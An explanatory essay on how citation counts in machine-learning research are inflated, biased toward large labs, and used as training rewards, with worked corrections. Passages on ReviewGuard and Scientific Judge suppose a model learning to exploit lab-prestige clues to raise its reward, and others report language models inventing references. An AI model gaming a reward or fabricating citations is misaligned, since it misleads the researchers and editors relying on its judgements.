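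ICLR publishes the reviews of rejected papers, so if a rejected paper has 300 citations, readers can check whether the reviewers found an error in the proof or just thought the idea was too simple.

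## What happens when citation counts become a target

When jobs and funding depend on a number, people find ways to raise it, and it becomes a worse guide to whatever it used to indicate. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Citation counts are easy to raise because adding a reference to a paper takes almost no effort.

### Citing the reviewers

Some authors believe that citing a likely reviewer improves a paper's chances. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, tested this at ICML 2020 and at the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). They could not simply compare scores from cited and uncited reviewers, because papers that cite their reviewers may be more relevant to the conference, and cited reviewers may be more senior or more expert. They therefore kept only papers with at least one reviewer whose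 work the paper cited and at least one whose work it did not. In simplified form, their model is

score = paper quality + reviewer characteristics + b × cited,

where "cited" is 1 if the paper cites the reviewer and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one reviewer's score from another's for the same paper removes the quality term, which nobody can observe. The reviewer characteristics are expertise, seniority and how much the reviewer had wanted to review the paper.

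The study covered 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers. When a paper cited a reviewer's work, that reviewer's expected score for the paper rose by 0.23 points on EC's five-point scale (plausible range 0.06 to 0.40) and by 0.16 points on ICML's six-point scale (0.05 to 0.27). A second ICML analysis, which matched cited and uncited reviewers with similar characteristics, estimated an increase of 0.42 points, but it included only 60 papers and its plausible range was 0.10 to 0.73.

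These effects are small for a typical paper. One extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.16 to 0.23 points would move it up by about 2%. That could still decide the outcome for a paper near the cutoff.

The study was observational, so the citation may not be the cause. A reviewer may rightly mark a paper down for failing to cite their closely related work. Stelmakh and colleagues removed such cases where they could, but not from the larger ICML analysis, where they estimate that about 5% of uncited reviewers had a valid complaint. Reviewers may also prefer papers that build on their own line of research, whether or not they notice the citation. Reviewers gave these scores before discussing the papers, so the effect on final decisions is unknown.

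Even an unconscious bias gives authors a reason to pad their reference lists. They can guess who will review their paper, and 30% of ICML submissions cited at least one of their reviewers. Stelmakh and colleagues mention a survey in which more than 40% of authors in several disciplines said they would add unnecessary references before submitting to a journal known for demanding them. Well-known researchers probably gain the most from this guessing, because their names come to mind most easily.

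### Buying citations

Authors can also buy citations or fabricate them. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a researcher at an invented university, used ChatGPT to write 20 papers under that name, and uploaded them to three preprint servers. The papers cited only the fictional researcher's work. Google Scholar credited the researcher with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. One server deleted the papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

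The team then paid a company $300 for 50 more citations, which appeared within weeks. The citations came from five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a chemistry journal, although the fictional researcher worked on fake news. Two of the five papers mentioned none of their listed references in the text.

Inflated profiles matter because evaluators look at them. In a survey of academics at ten top universities, most of the 574 who replied said they consider citations when they assess candidates, and over 60% of those get the numbers mainly from Google Scholar. The researchers had emailed more than 30,000 people, so those who replied may not be typical.

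It is unclear how many researchers buy citations. Ibrahim and colleagues found 114 highly irregular profiles among about 1.6 million, but they looked only at authors whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in a year. As a warning sign, they propose an index equal to the largest number n such that n papers each cite the researcher at least n times. About 99% of scientists with at least 100 citations score 12 or less, while five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. The index would miss small purchases. The 50 citations the team bought came from five papers, so they could not have raised the score above 5.

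Google Scholar has long been open to manipulation. For *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2012) put six fake documents on a university website and gained 774 citations for 129 papers. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) reported that the service still appeared to have done nothing about the problem as of May 2025.

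Language models have made fake papers easier to produce. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes preprints that seem designed to inflate particular researchers' citation counts. The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations* reports that whoever made them used language models to rephrase real papers. The researchers who gained most deny any involvement, and nobody has established who uploaded the preprints. A strange citation pattern is therefore good evidence that a count is inflated, but not that the researcher who benefits is responsible.

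None of these cases shows how common the practice is in machine learning. arXiv is harder to abuse than the three servers in the experiment. It requires new users to have an email address from a credible research institution or an endorsement from another scientist, and the fictional researcher never got an account. But a machine-learning paper can gain citations on Google Scholar from fake documents posted elsewhere.

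### References to papers that don't exist

At least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, about 1% of the total, cited work that does not exist, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). The paper also reports more than 50 invented references in submissions to ICLR 2026, some of them in papers that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked 17,842 papers from three leading language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software extracted about 740,000 references, then flagged those that mentioned arXiv or one of the conferences but matched no title in several databases. The researchers checked the flagged references by hand and found invented ones in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. These figures are lower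 bounds, partly because the software skipped references that mentioned neither arXiv nor the conferences.

Language models are a likely source of citations to papers that don't exist, since they often make up plausible titles. Sakai and colleagues warn against assuming this in every case, because authors may have copied a faulty entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

An invented reference usually adds nothing to a real paper's citation count, but it suggests that the authors never opened the source and the reviewers didn't check it. If a language model supplied the whole reference list, even the real references are poor evidence of what influenced the authors, but each still adds one to someone's citation count.

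### Which papers language models suggest

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested which papers language models choose when they have to supply references. They took 166 machine-learning papers from AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR that appeared online after GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4 could not have memorised their reference lists. They gave GPT-4 each paper's authors, conference, abstract and introduction, with numbers in place of the references, and asked it to suggest a paper for each number without access to a search engine.

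About 64% of the references GPT-4 suggested were real papers. The median citation count of these papers was 1,326 higher than that of the references the human authors chose. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were also biased toward highly cited papers.

GPT-4 tended to suggest older papers, but the gap remained when the researchers compared papers from the same period, and when they accounted for title length, number of authors and place of publication. They did not control for the authors' institutions, so the study does not show whether the models favour large labs in particular.

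The preference may come from memory, because famous papers appear more often in a model's training text. GPT-4 was more likely to invent a paper where the human authors had cited a less famous one, so leaving out invented papers could exaggerate the gap. But the gap was still 1,257 citations when the researchers also left out the human references that corresponded to the invented papers.

These models are now old, and many current tools search for papers instead of relying on memory. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, retrieves papers and writes a report that cites them. In *Making AI citations count with Asta*, its developers Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025) compared Asta's citations with those in papers published over the same months of 2025. The 1% of papers that Asta cited most received 10.4% of its citations, while the 1% that human authors cited most received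 23.2% of theirs. The developers first reported a wider gap, 9.2% against 30.6%, but corrected it in November 2026 after finding that their method made Asta's citations look more evenly spread than they were.

Asta's result doesn't contradict the GPT-4 test. Algaba and colleagues measured how famous the suggested papers already were, while the Asta comparison measured how heavily each source's citations were concentrated on the papers it cited most, whether or not those were famous. The five papers Asta cited most were all well-known work from Google or OpenAI, but that may partly reflect the questions it was asked, since most of its users were AI researchers.

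If authors accept suggestions from language models that favour famous papers, those papers gain citations, appear more often in later models' training data, and are suggested even more. This would strengthen cumulative advantage. Algaba and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. Testing it would require knowing which suggestions authors keep and which papers they would have cited without help.

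### Citations as a reward for research ideas

AI developers have also begun to train models directly on citation counts. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose research ideas with long-term impact, and measures impact by citations.

They first made 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers from the same subcategory and about the same date. The gap in citations had to be at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count, so a paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that had 25 but not one that had 30. They labeled the more cited paper "preferred". About 83% of the pairs were in physics and 10% in computer science.

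In the second step, they trained a language model, Scientific Judge, to predict the labels. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons in writing, and picks one. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model answers each question eight times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The best version was right on 82.7% of 1,000 new pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order was reversed.

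In the third step, a second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes eight follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea earns

reward = comparisons won / 7.

An idea that beats five of the other seven earns a reward of 0.71. No citation counts exist for these ideas, so the reward depends entirely on what Scientific Judge learned from earlier papers.

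Three other language models then predicted, in 81.5% of comparisons, that the trained model's ideas would get more citations than those of its untrained version. The figure was 73.0% when the researchers used a judge with no citation training, so learning from citations added only 8.5 percentage points. Nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked.

### How a lab's advantage could enter the training

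Tong and colleagues matched papers by topic and date but not by institution, so a Google paper could be paired with one from a little-known university and labeled the better paper partly because of Google's name. Suppose the two papers are equally good, but fame and publicity multiply the Google paper's expected citations by 1.5, the higher of the rough estimates for large labs. With a typical spread in citation counts, the Google paper would have more citations in about 60% of such pairs, rather than 50%.

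Scientific Judge's input leaves out authors and affiliations, but an abstract can contain clues to them, such as the name of a company's model or an experiment that only a few labs could afford. If papers with these clues tend to have more citations, the judge gets more reward for favouring those papers. Scientific Thinker could then get more reward for proposing ideas that resemble a large lab's work, even when other ideas are just as good.

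In one test after training, the researchers controlled for institution by using 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same university computer scientist. The trained judges still did better than the untrained ones, so Scientific Judge must have learned more than which institutions get cited. But it may still rank Google's papers above that professor's, and the test did not remove any lab advantage from the training data.

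*ReviewGuard* describes a model that rates papers for conference editors. In the first stage, its developers trained a language model on 16,861 papers and their reviews, so that it learned to write reviews and give ratings like a human reviewer. In the second stage, the model wrote four reviews of each of 5,567 accepted papers, with a rating r from 1 to 10. For a paper with c citations, the target rating is

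t = c / 5, up to a maximum of 10,

and the reward is

10 − 1.8 × |r − t|,

plus a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and r is at least 7.

Two equally good papers might have 20 and 40 citations because the second came from a famous lab. Their targets would then be 4 and 8. A model that rates both papers 6 gets a reward of 6.4 for each, but rating them 4 and 8 would get it 10 for each. If the text contains any clue to which paper came from the lab, training rewards the model for using it.

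The main version of the reward uses raw citation counts, with no adjustment for topic, age or institution. The developers also trained a version that adjusts for topic and year, but not for institution. The prompt leaves out authors' names and affiliations, and removing any that remained in the text lowered the correlation between ratings and citations only from 0.776 to 0.768 on the 1,000 most-cited papers in the test set. The model can therefore predict citations without names. The developers acknowledge that it could still infer prestige from the text, and they did not check whether its ratings favour some institutions.

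The developers found that authors' past citation records alone had a correlation of 0.42 with a paper's later citations, not far below the 0.49 for human reviewers' ratings. Some of this may be because successful authors write better papers, but it suggests that a model trained on citations could improve its predictions by recognising the work of well-known authors.

### The community's verdict

Tong and colleagues defend citations as a verdict the community reaches over years, as researchers decide which work to use. Hiring experts to compare 720,341 pairs of papers would be very expensive and would capture far fewer people's opinions. *ReviewGuard* likewise argues that citations are the only objective measure of impact available at scale, and notes that a better measure could replace them in the reward.

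The best evidence for this defence is that training Scientific Judge only on citations also raised its accuracy at predicting ICLR review scores, from 76.8% to 88.5%. Reviewers usually don't see authors' names, so the judge has probably learned something about what experts value in papers. The test was fairly easy, though, because it compared papers from the top and bottom tenths of the scores.

Scientific Judge also got better at predicting how much attention papers received in the news and on social media, from 78.1% to 86.3%. Citation counts seem to reflect what makes a paper popular as well as what makes it good.

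Both projects show that a model can learn to predict citations from a paper's text, but not that the papers or ideas it ranks higher are better. The claim that such a model would favour large labs is only an inference. Researchers could test it by removing clues to the lab, such as product names, from abstracts and checking whether the model's rankings change.

A model like this could also make its own predictions come true. If editors gave less exposure to papers with low predicted citations, fewer people would read and cite them, and the predictions would look accurate. *ReviewGuard* therefore warns against using its model to accept, reject or promote papers. Another reason it gives is that authors might rewrite their titles and abstracts to raise their scores, though it does not test how easily they could do this.

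## Correcting citation counts for the advantage of large labs

A developer who trains a model on citation counts, or a committee that uses them in hiring, could first try to remove the part of a large lab's lead that does not reflect better papers. Some corrections drop citations that are weak evidence of merit. Others keep every citation but change the group each paper is compared with.

### Dropping citations from the same organisation

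The simplest correction is to ignore every citation from a paper that shares an organisation with the cited one, so a Google paper gets no credit when other Google researchers cite it. This removes citations that authors make because they know their colleagues' work best or want to promote it. But it can also remove citations that are evidence of quality, since colleagues may be the first to try a method and find that it works.

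Joint papers complicate the rule. If Google and Stanford researchers write a paper together, a strict version also drops citations from every other group at Stanford. But someone who left Google last year can keep citing their old team, and those citations still count.

Dropping internal citations probably changes little. If a lab got 10% of its citations from its own papers, dropping them would reduce a twofold lead over universities to 1.8-fold, even if universities had no internal citations. The true share is unclear because the available studies compare whole sectors, not single companies. Gnewuch and Ruas sorted papers by funding and found that industry-funded papers were only slightly more likely than other papers to cite industry-funded work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) compared types of institution and also found that industry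 favoured its own papers, more strongly than academia favoured its own.

The rule also fails to remove the later citations that a paper attracts because of its internal ones. Under the version of cumulative advantage that Newman fitted to network science, a paper with ten early citations from colleagues can expect about 2.6 times as many later citations as an equally good paper with none.

### Separating use from mention

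Many papers that cite a lab's technical report only mention its model in the introduction or copy its score into a results table as a baseline. Another correction therefore counts only citations from papers that use or extend the work. It assumes that the other citations carry no information about quality, although authors tend to choose strong baselines.

Many papers cite AI models without using them. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify citations to 1,629 AI models in 522,248 papers from all fields of science. They estimate that 2.5% of all publications in 2024 cited such a model only as background, 1.1% used one unchanged, and 0.3% customised one. By these estimates, about 36% of the citing papers used a model they cited.

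Nobody can read half a million papers, so this correction depends on software that labels the purpose of each citation. Researchers usually test such software on two sets of sentences that people have labelled, ACL-ARC and SciCite. ACL-ARC comes from language-processing papers and uses six labels, including background, use, extension and comparison. SciCite covers more fields but uses only three labels: background, method and result.

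The usual score is built on precision (P), the share of the software's labels that are right, and recall (R), the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

With a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, F1 is 0.72. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all the purposes, so a rare purpose counts as much as a common one.

In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) tested eight language models, giving them only instructions and at most six examples, and also fine-tuned smaller classifiers on labelled citations. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025) had tested both approaches on other language models. The highest scores that Bezerra and Amancio list come from CiteFusion, a 2025 system that combines several classifiers.

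| Method | ACL-ARC | SciCite |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model, 2025 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Best prompted model, 2026 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned language model, 2025 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuned smaller classifier, 2026 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| CiteFusion, 2025 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The studies used different subsets of the sentences, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Bezerra and Amancio prompted models with at most 20 billion parameters, and the much larger models now available may do better.

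Some of the citations that matter most for this correction are the hardest to classify. On ACL-ARC, one of Bezerra and Amancio's best models recognised citations that signal an extension of earlier work in only 5 of 16 attempts, though the test contained just four such citations, each classified four times. On SciCite, where the sample was far larger, the same model mistook 30% of method citations for background.

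Even a low error rate per sentence can also mislabel many papers. In Trišović and colleagues' checks, their classifier labelled 4.6% of background sentences as use or customisation. If the errors are independent, a paper that mentions a model ten times, always as background, has a 38% chance of at least one wrong label. Trišović and colleagues adjusted their totals for this. They calculate that using a language model's labels without adjustment would have overstated customisation by 124%.

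Even a perfect classifier would miss influence that authors don't express in their text. In *MUSES*, Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) asked authors in many fields which works had shaped or inspired their papers. A classifier that read the passages citing those works labelled only 7.6% of the works as ones the paper built on. It probably didn't overlook many, since in a separate check it found 93% of the passages that human readers had labelled that way. More likely, authors often cite a paper that inspired them in the same neutral terms as any other. If so, a correction based on the text would drop much of the influence it is supposed to keep.

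The results also depend on how researchers word the prompt. *The backbone of science* (Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues, 2026) used two similar prompts to have a language model pick out each paper's most important references. In language processing, the model kept about a fifth of the citations with each prompt, but on average only 30% of the references it picked for a paper with at least one prompt were picked with both. One well-known paper on finding communities in networks had 484 citations, of which the model kept 67 with one prompt and 146 with the other.

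Overall rankings changed much less. In language processing, the correlation between full and filtered citation counts was 0.93 for one prompt and 0.95 for the other, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that full counts reliably reflect relative impact. I'm not convinced, because filtered counts agreed just as closely with counts based on the same number of references chosen at random. A paper with a thousand citations will keep many of them under almost any filter. Bezerra and Amancio cite an earlier study in which filtering by purpose changed which papers ranked as most central. Neither result shows whether filtering narrows the gap between large labs and universities.

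### Weighting by influence

Instead of deciding what each citation is for, one can estimate how much the cited work mattered to the citing paper. If citation i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 (incidental) and 1 (essential), then

weighted count = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

Semantic Scholar weights citations in a simple way. It labels some "highly influential", which amounts to giving them a weight of 1 and the rest 0. Its help page, *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, refers readers to a 2015 method and states that the label requires the full text of the citing paper.

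Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, developed that method on language-processing papers. An expert judged 14.6% of 465 citations important, meaning that the citing paper used or extended the work. This is close to the 18% of references that authors in Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey said had a major influence on them. Valenzuela and colleagues then trained a classifier on clues such as how often the citing paper mentions the work, in which sections, and whether phrases like "we follow" appear nearby.

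The classifier found 90% of the important citations, and 65% of those it flagged were important. That means it flagged about 94 of the 465 citations, 61 correctly and 33 by mistake, which is much better than guessing.

Influence weighting may do little to reduce a large lab's lead, because citations from papers that use the lab's model or software still get full credit. The classifier also counts a shared author as a sign that a citation is important, because researchers often extend their own work. That could favour a lab whose staff write long series of papers, and it conflicts with a rule that drops internal citations. Valenzuela and colleagues did not test whether the classifier makes different errors for companies and universities, and Semantic Scholar may have changed its classifier since 2015.

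### Comparing a paper with its neighbours

Matching compares each paper's citation count with those of the most similar papers from the same year, without adjusting the counts. It is a finer version of the field-year percentile because every paper gets its own comparison group. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* used matching for conferences, and the same method would work for labs. Software turned each paper's title and abstract into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their content, and found the three papers with the closest vectors. The median similarity was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

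For a paper with c citations and three matches with c₁, c₂ and c₃, the relative count is

(1 + c) / [(1 + c₁)(1 + c₂)(1 + c₃)]^(1/3).

A paper with 120 citations whose matches have 30, 40 and 60 scores about 2.8, so it has nearly three times as many citations as its typical match. The cube root gives a geometric mean, which stops one famous match from dominating the comparison.

Matching removes differences due to topic and year, but not the effect of a lab's name or publicity. Measuring that effect by matching requires assuming that papers with similar abstracts are equally good. Some lab papers also have no close match, because no university could have trained the model they describe. Leaving those papers out would exclude some of the work for which the labs' resources matter most.

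Comparing papers within one lab removes more of a large lab's advantage, because the papers share a name, computers and communications staff. If two papers on the same topic came out of Google in the same month and one has five times as many citations, Google's name is unlikely to be the reason. The comparison assumes that the lab promotes its papers equally, but it may issue a press release for only one of them. A manager can use the comparison to help decide which of a lab's projects to continue, but a hiring committee can't use it to compare candidates from different places unless it also assumes that those places produce equally good work.

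### A worked example

In this invented example, a paper from a large lab has 400 citations. Of these, 240 come from outside papers that only name its model and 40 come from the same lab. Removing both kinds leaves 120. A university paper on the same topic and from the same year has 60 citations, and removing 10 of the same two kinds leaves 50. After the same filtering, the median paper on this topic has 100 citations if it comes from a large lab and 10 if it comes from a university.

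| | Lab paper | University paper |
|---|---|---|
| All citations | 400 | 60 |
| Removed | 280 | 10 |
| Remaining | 120 | 50 |
| Group median | 100 | 10 |
| Remaining ÷ group median | 1.2 | 5.0 |

The lab paper starts with 6.7 times as many citations as the university paper and still has 2.4 times as many after filtering. Dividing each count by the median for its group reverses the order. The university paper scores more than four times as high because its count is far above the university median, while the lab paper's is only slightly above the lab median.

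Classification errors would change the two papers' filtered counts by different proportions. Suppose the software misses 30% of the citations that use or extend a paper and wrongly keeps 10% of those that only name it, which is roughly in line with Bezerra and Amancio's tests. The lab paper would end up with 108 citations, of which 84 were kept correctly and 24 wrongly. The university paper would have about 35, since it had few bare mentions to misclassify. The lab paper would then have about 3.1 times as many citations as the university paper, compared with 2.4 times if the software made no errors.

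### When the correction goes too far

Dividing by the group median assumes that large labs write no better papers than universities. The median lab paper may have more citations because of the lab's name, careful experiments or talented staff, and the division removes all of these effects. If large labs doubled the usefulness of every paper they wrote, and their citations doubled as a result, their median would also double and their corrected scores would stay the same.

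A better correction would divide only by the part of the advantage that is bias. In the example, the lab paper stays ahead unless bias multiplied its remaining citations by more than 2.4 (120/50). The rough estimates for a famous name and publicity came to a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and dividing 120 by 1.5 leaves 80, still above 50. Those estimates could be too low, but bias would have to be much larger than they suggest to justify the reversal.

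The assumed tenfold gap between medians is also much wider than the twofold gap that Gnewuch and Ruas found at ten conferences. With their medians of 86 and 44, the scores would be 1.4 and 1.1, and the lab paper would stay ahead. (Those medians include all citations, so this is only a rough check.)

The correction also depends on which labs are grouped together. In the data on generative AI research, OpenAI's papers averaged nearly nine times as many citations as Microsoft's. If all large labs shared a single median, OpenAI's fame would raise it and so lower a Microsoft paper's corrected count.

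I would therefore report the filtered counts without dividing by group medians, or show the result for several assumed levels of bias. If the university paper ranks higher only when bias exceeds 2.4, readers can decide whether a bias that large is plausible.

### What "bias-aware" models correct

Some citation-prediction models are said to address bias, but of a different kind from the advantage of large labs. *From Newborn to Impact* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called BA-Cite, which predicts a new computer-science paper's citations over five years. In that paper, "bias" means that most models predict badly for papers with few citations, because a small number of famous papers dominate the training.

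BA-Cite first estimates a paper's early exposure from features that include its authors' reputation, its conference or journal, and whether its code is public. It then predicts citations from that estimate and the other features, without using the conference or journal directly. Training also gives extra weight to papers from either more prestigious or less prestigious venues, whichever group the model predicts less accurately.

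Lu and colleagues report that BA-Cite reduced errors by around 13% and improved rankings by 5.5% compared with earlier methods. Errors fell by about 20% on one dataset but by only 3% to 9% on the other. BA-Cite still predicts the raw citation count, and it still uses the authors' reputation, including the prestige of their institutions, as an input. If a famous lab's name brings extra citations, an accurate model should predict them. BA-Cite could help to forecast which papers will become popular, but it does not estimate how many citations a paper would have had without its lab's name.

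### Reading the papers instead

Three widely known sets of guidelines recommend relying less on numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which journal editors and publishers began drafting in 2012, asks institutions not to judge papers or researchers by journal-based measures such as the impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. It states that a paper's content matters far more than where it was published. The closest equivalent in machine learning is judging papers by conference. But a committee could follow this advice and still rank candidates by raw citation counts, which would preserve the advantage of large labs.

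The Leiden Manifesto, which five specialists in research evaluation published in *Nature* in 2015, deals with citation counts more directly. Its ten principles include using numbers to support expert judgement, not replace it, adjusting for differences between fields, letting researchers check the data about themselves, and avoiding false precision. The last principle rules out treating scores of 1.2 and 5.0 as exact when they depend on an uncertain classifier and a debatable choice of group.

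The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment grew out of a European agreement in 2022. Its members commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review as the central method and numbers as supporting evidence. They also agree to stop using the impact factor and the h-index inappropriately. None of the three documents contains a formula for correcting the advantage of large labs.

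The main objection to expert reading is that it takes too much time when there are many papers. If 300 people apply for a job with ten papers each, and a careful reading takes two hours, reading them all would take 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. Conferences already struggle to find enough reviewers, and anyone who reads for a hiring committee has less time to review.

A committee can reduce its reading by asking applicants to name their two best papers, since authors' own rankings predicted citations fairly well at ICML. Reading two papers from each of 20 finalists takes 80 hours. But if the committee chooses the finalists by citation count, the large labs' advantage will affect the outcome before anyone opens a paper. Choosing them from short summaries with names and employers removed would avoid some of that effect, but the judgements would be less reliable.

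Expert reading could also help set the size of a correction. A funder could pair 100 lab papers with 100 university papers that match them in topic, year and filtered citation count, remove the names, and have experts judge which paper in each pair is better. Reading each paper once would take about 400 hours. If the experts usually preferred the university papers, that would mean the filtered counts still favour large labs. If they showed no preference, dividing by group medians would make the counts a worse measure of quality.
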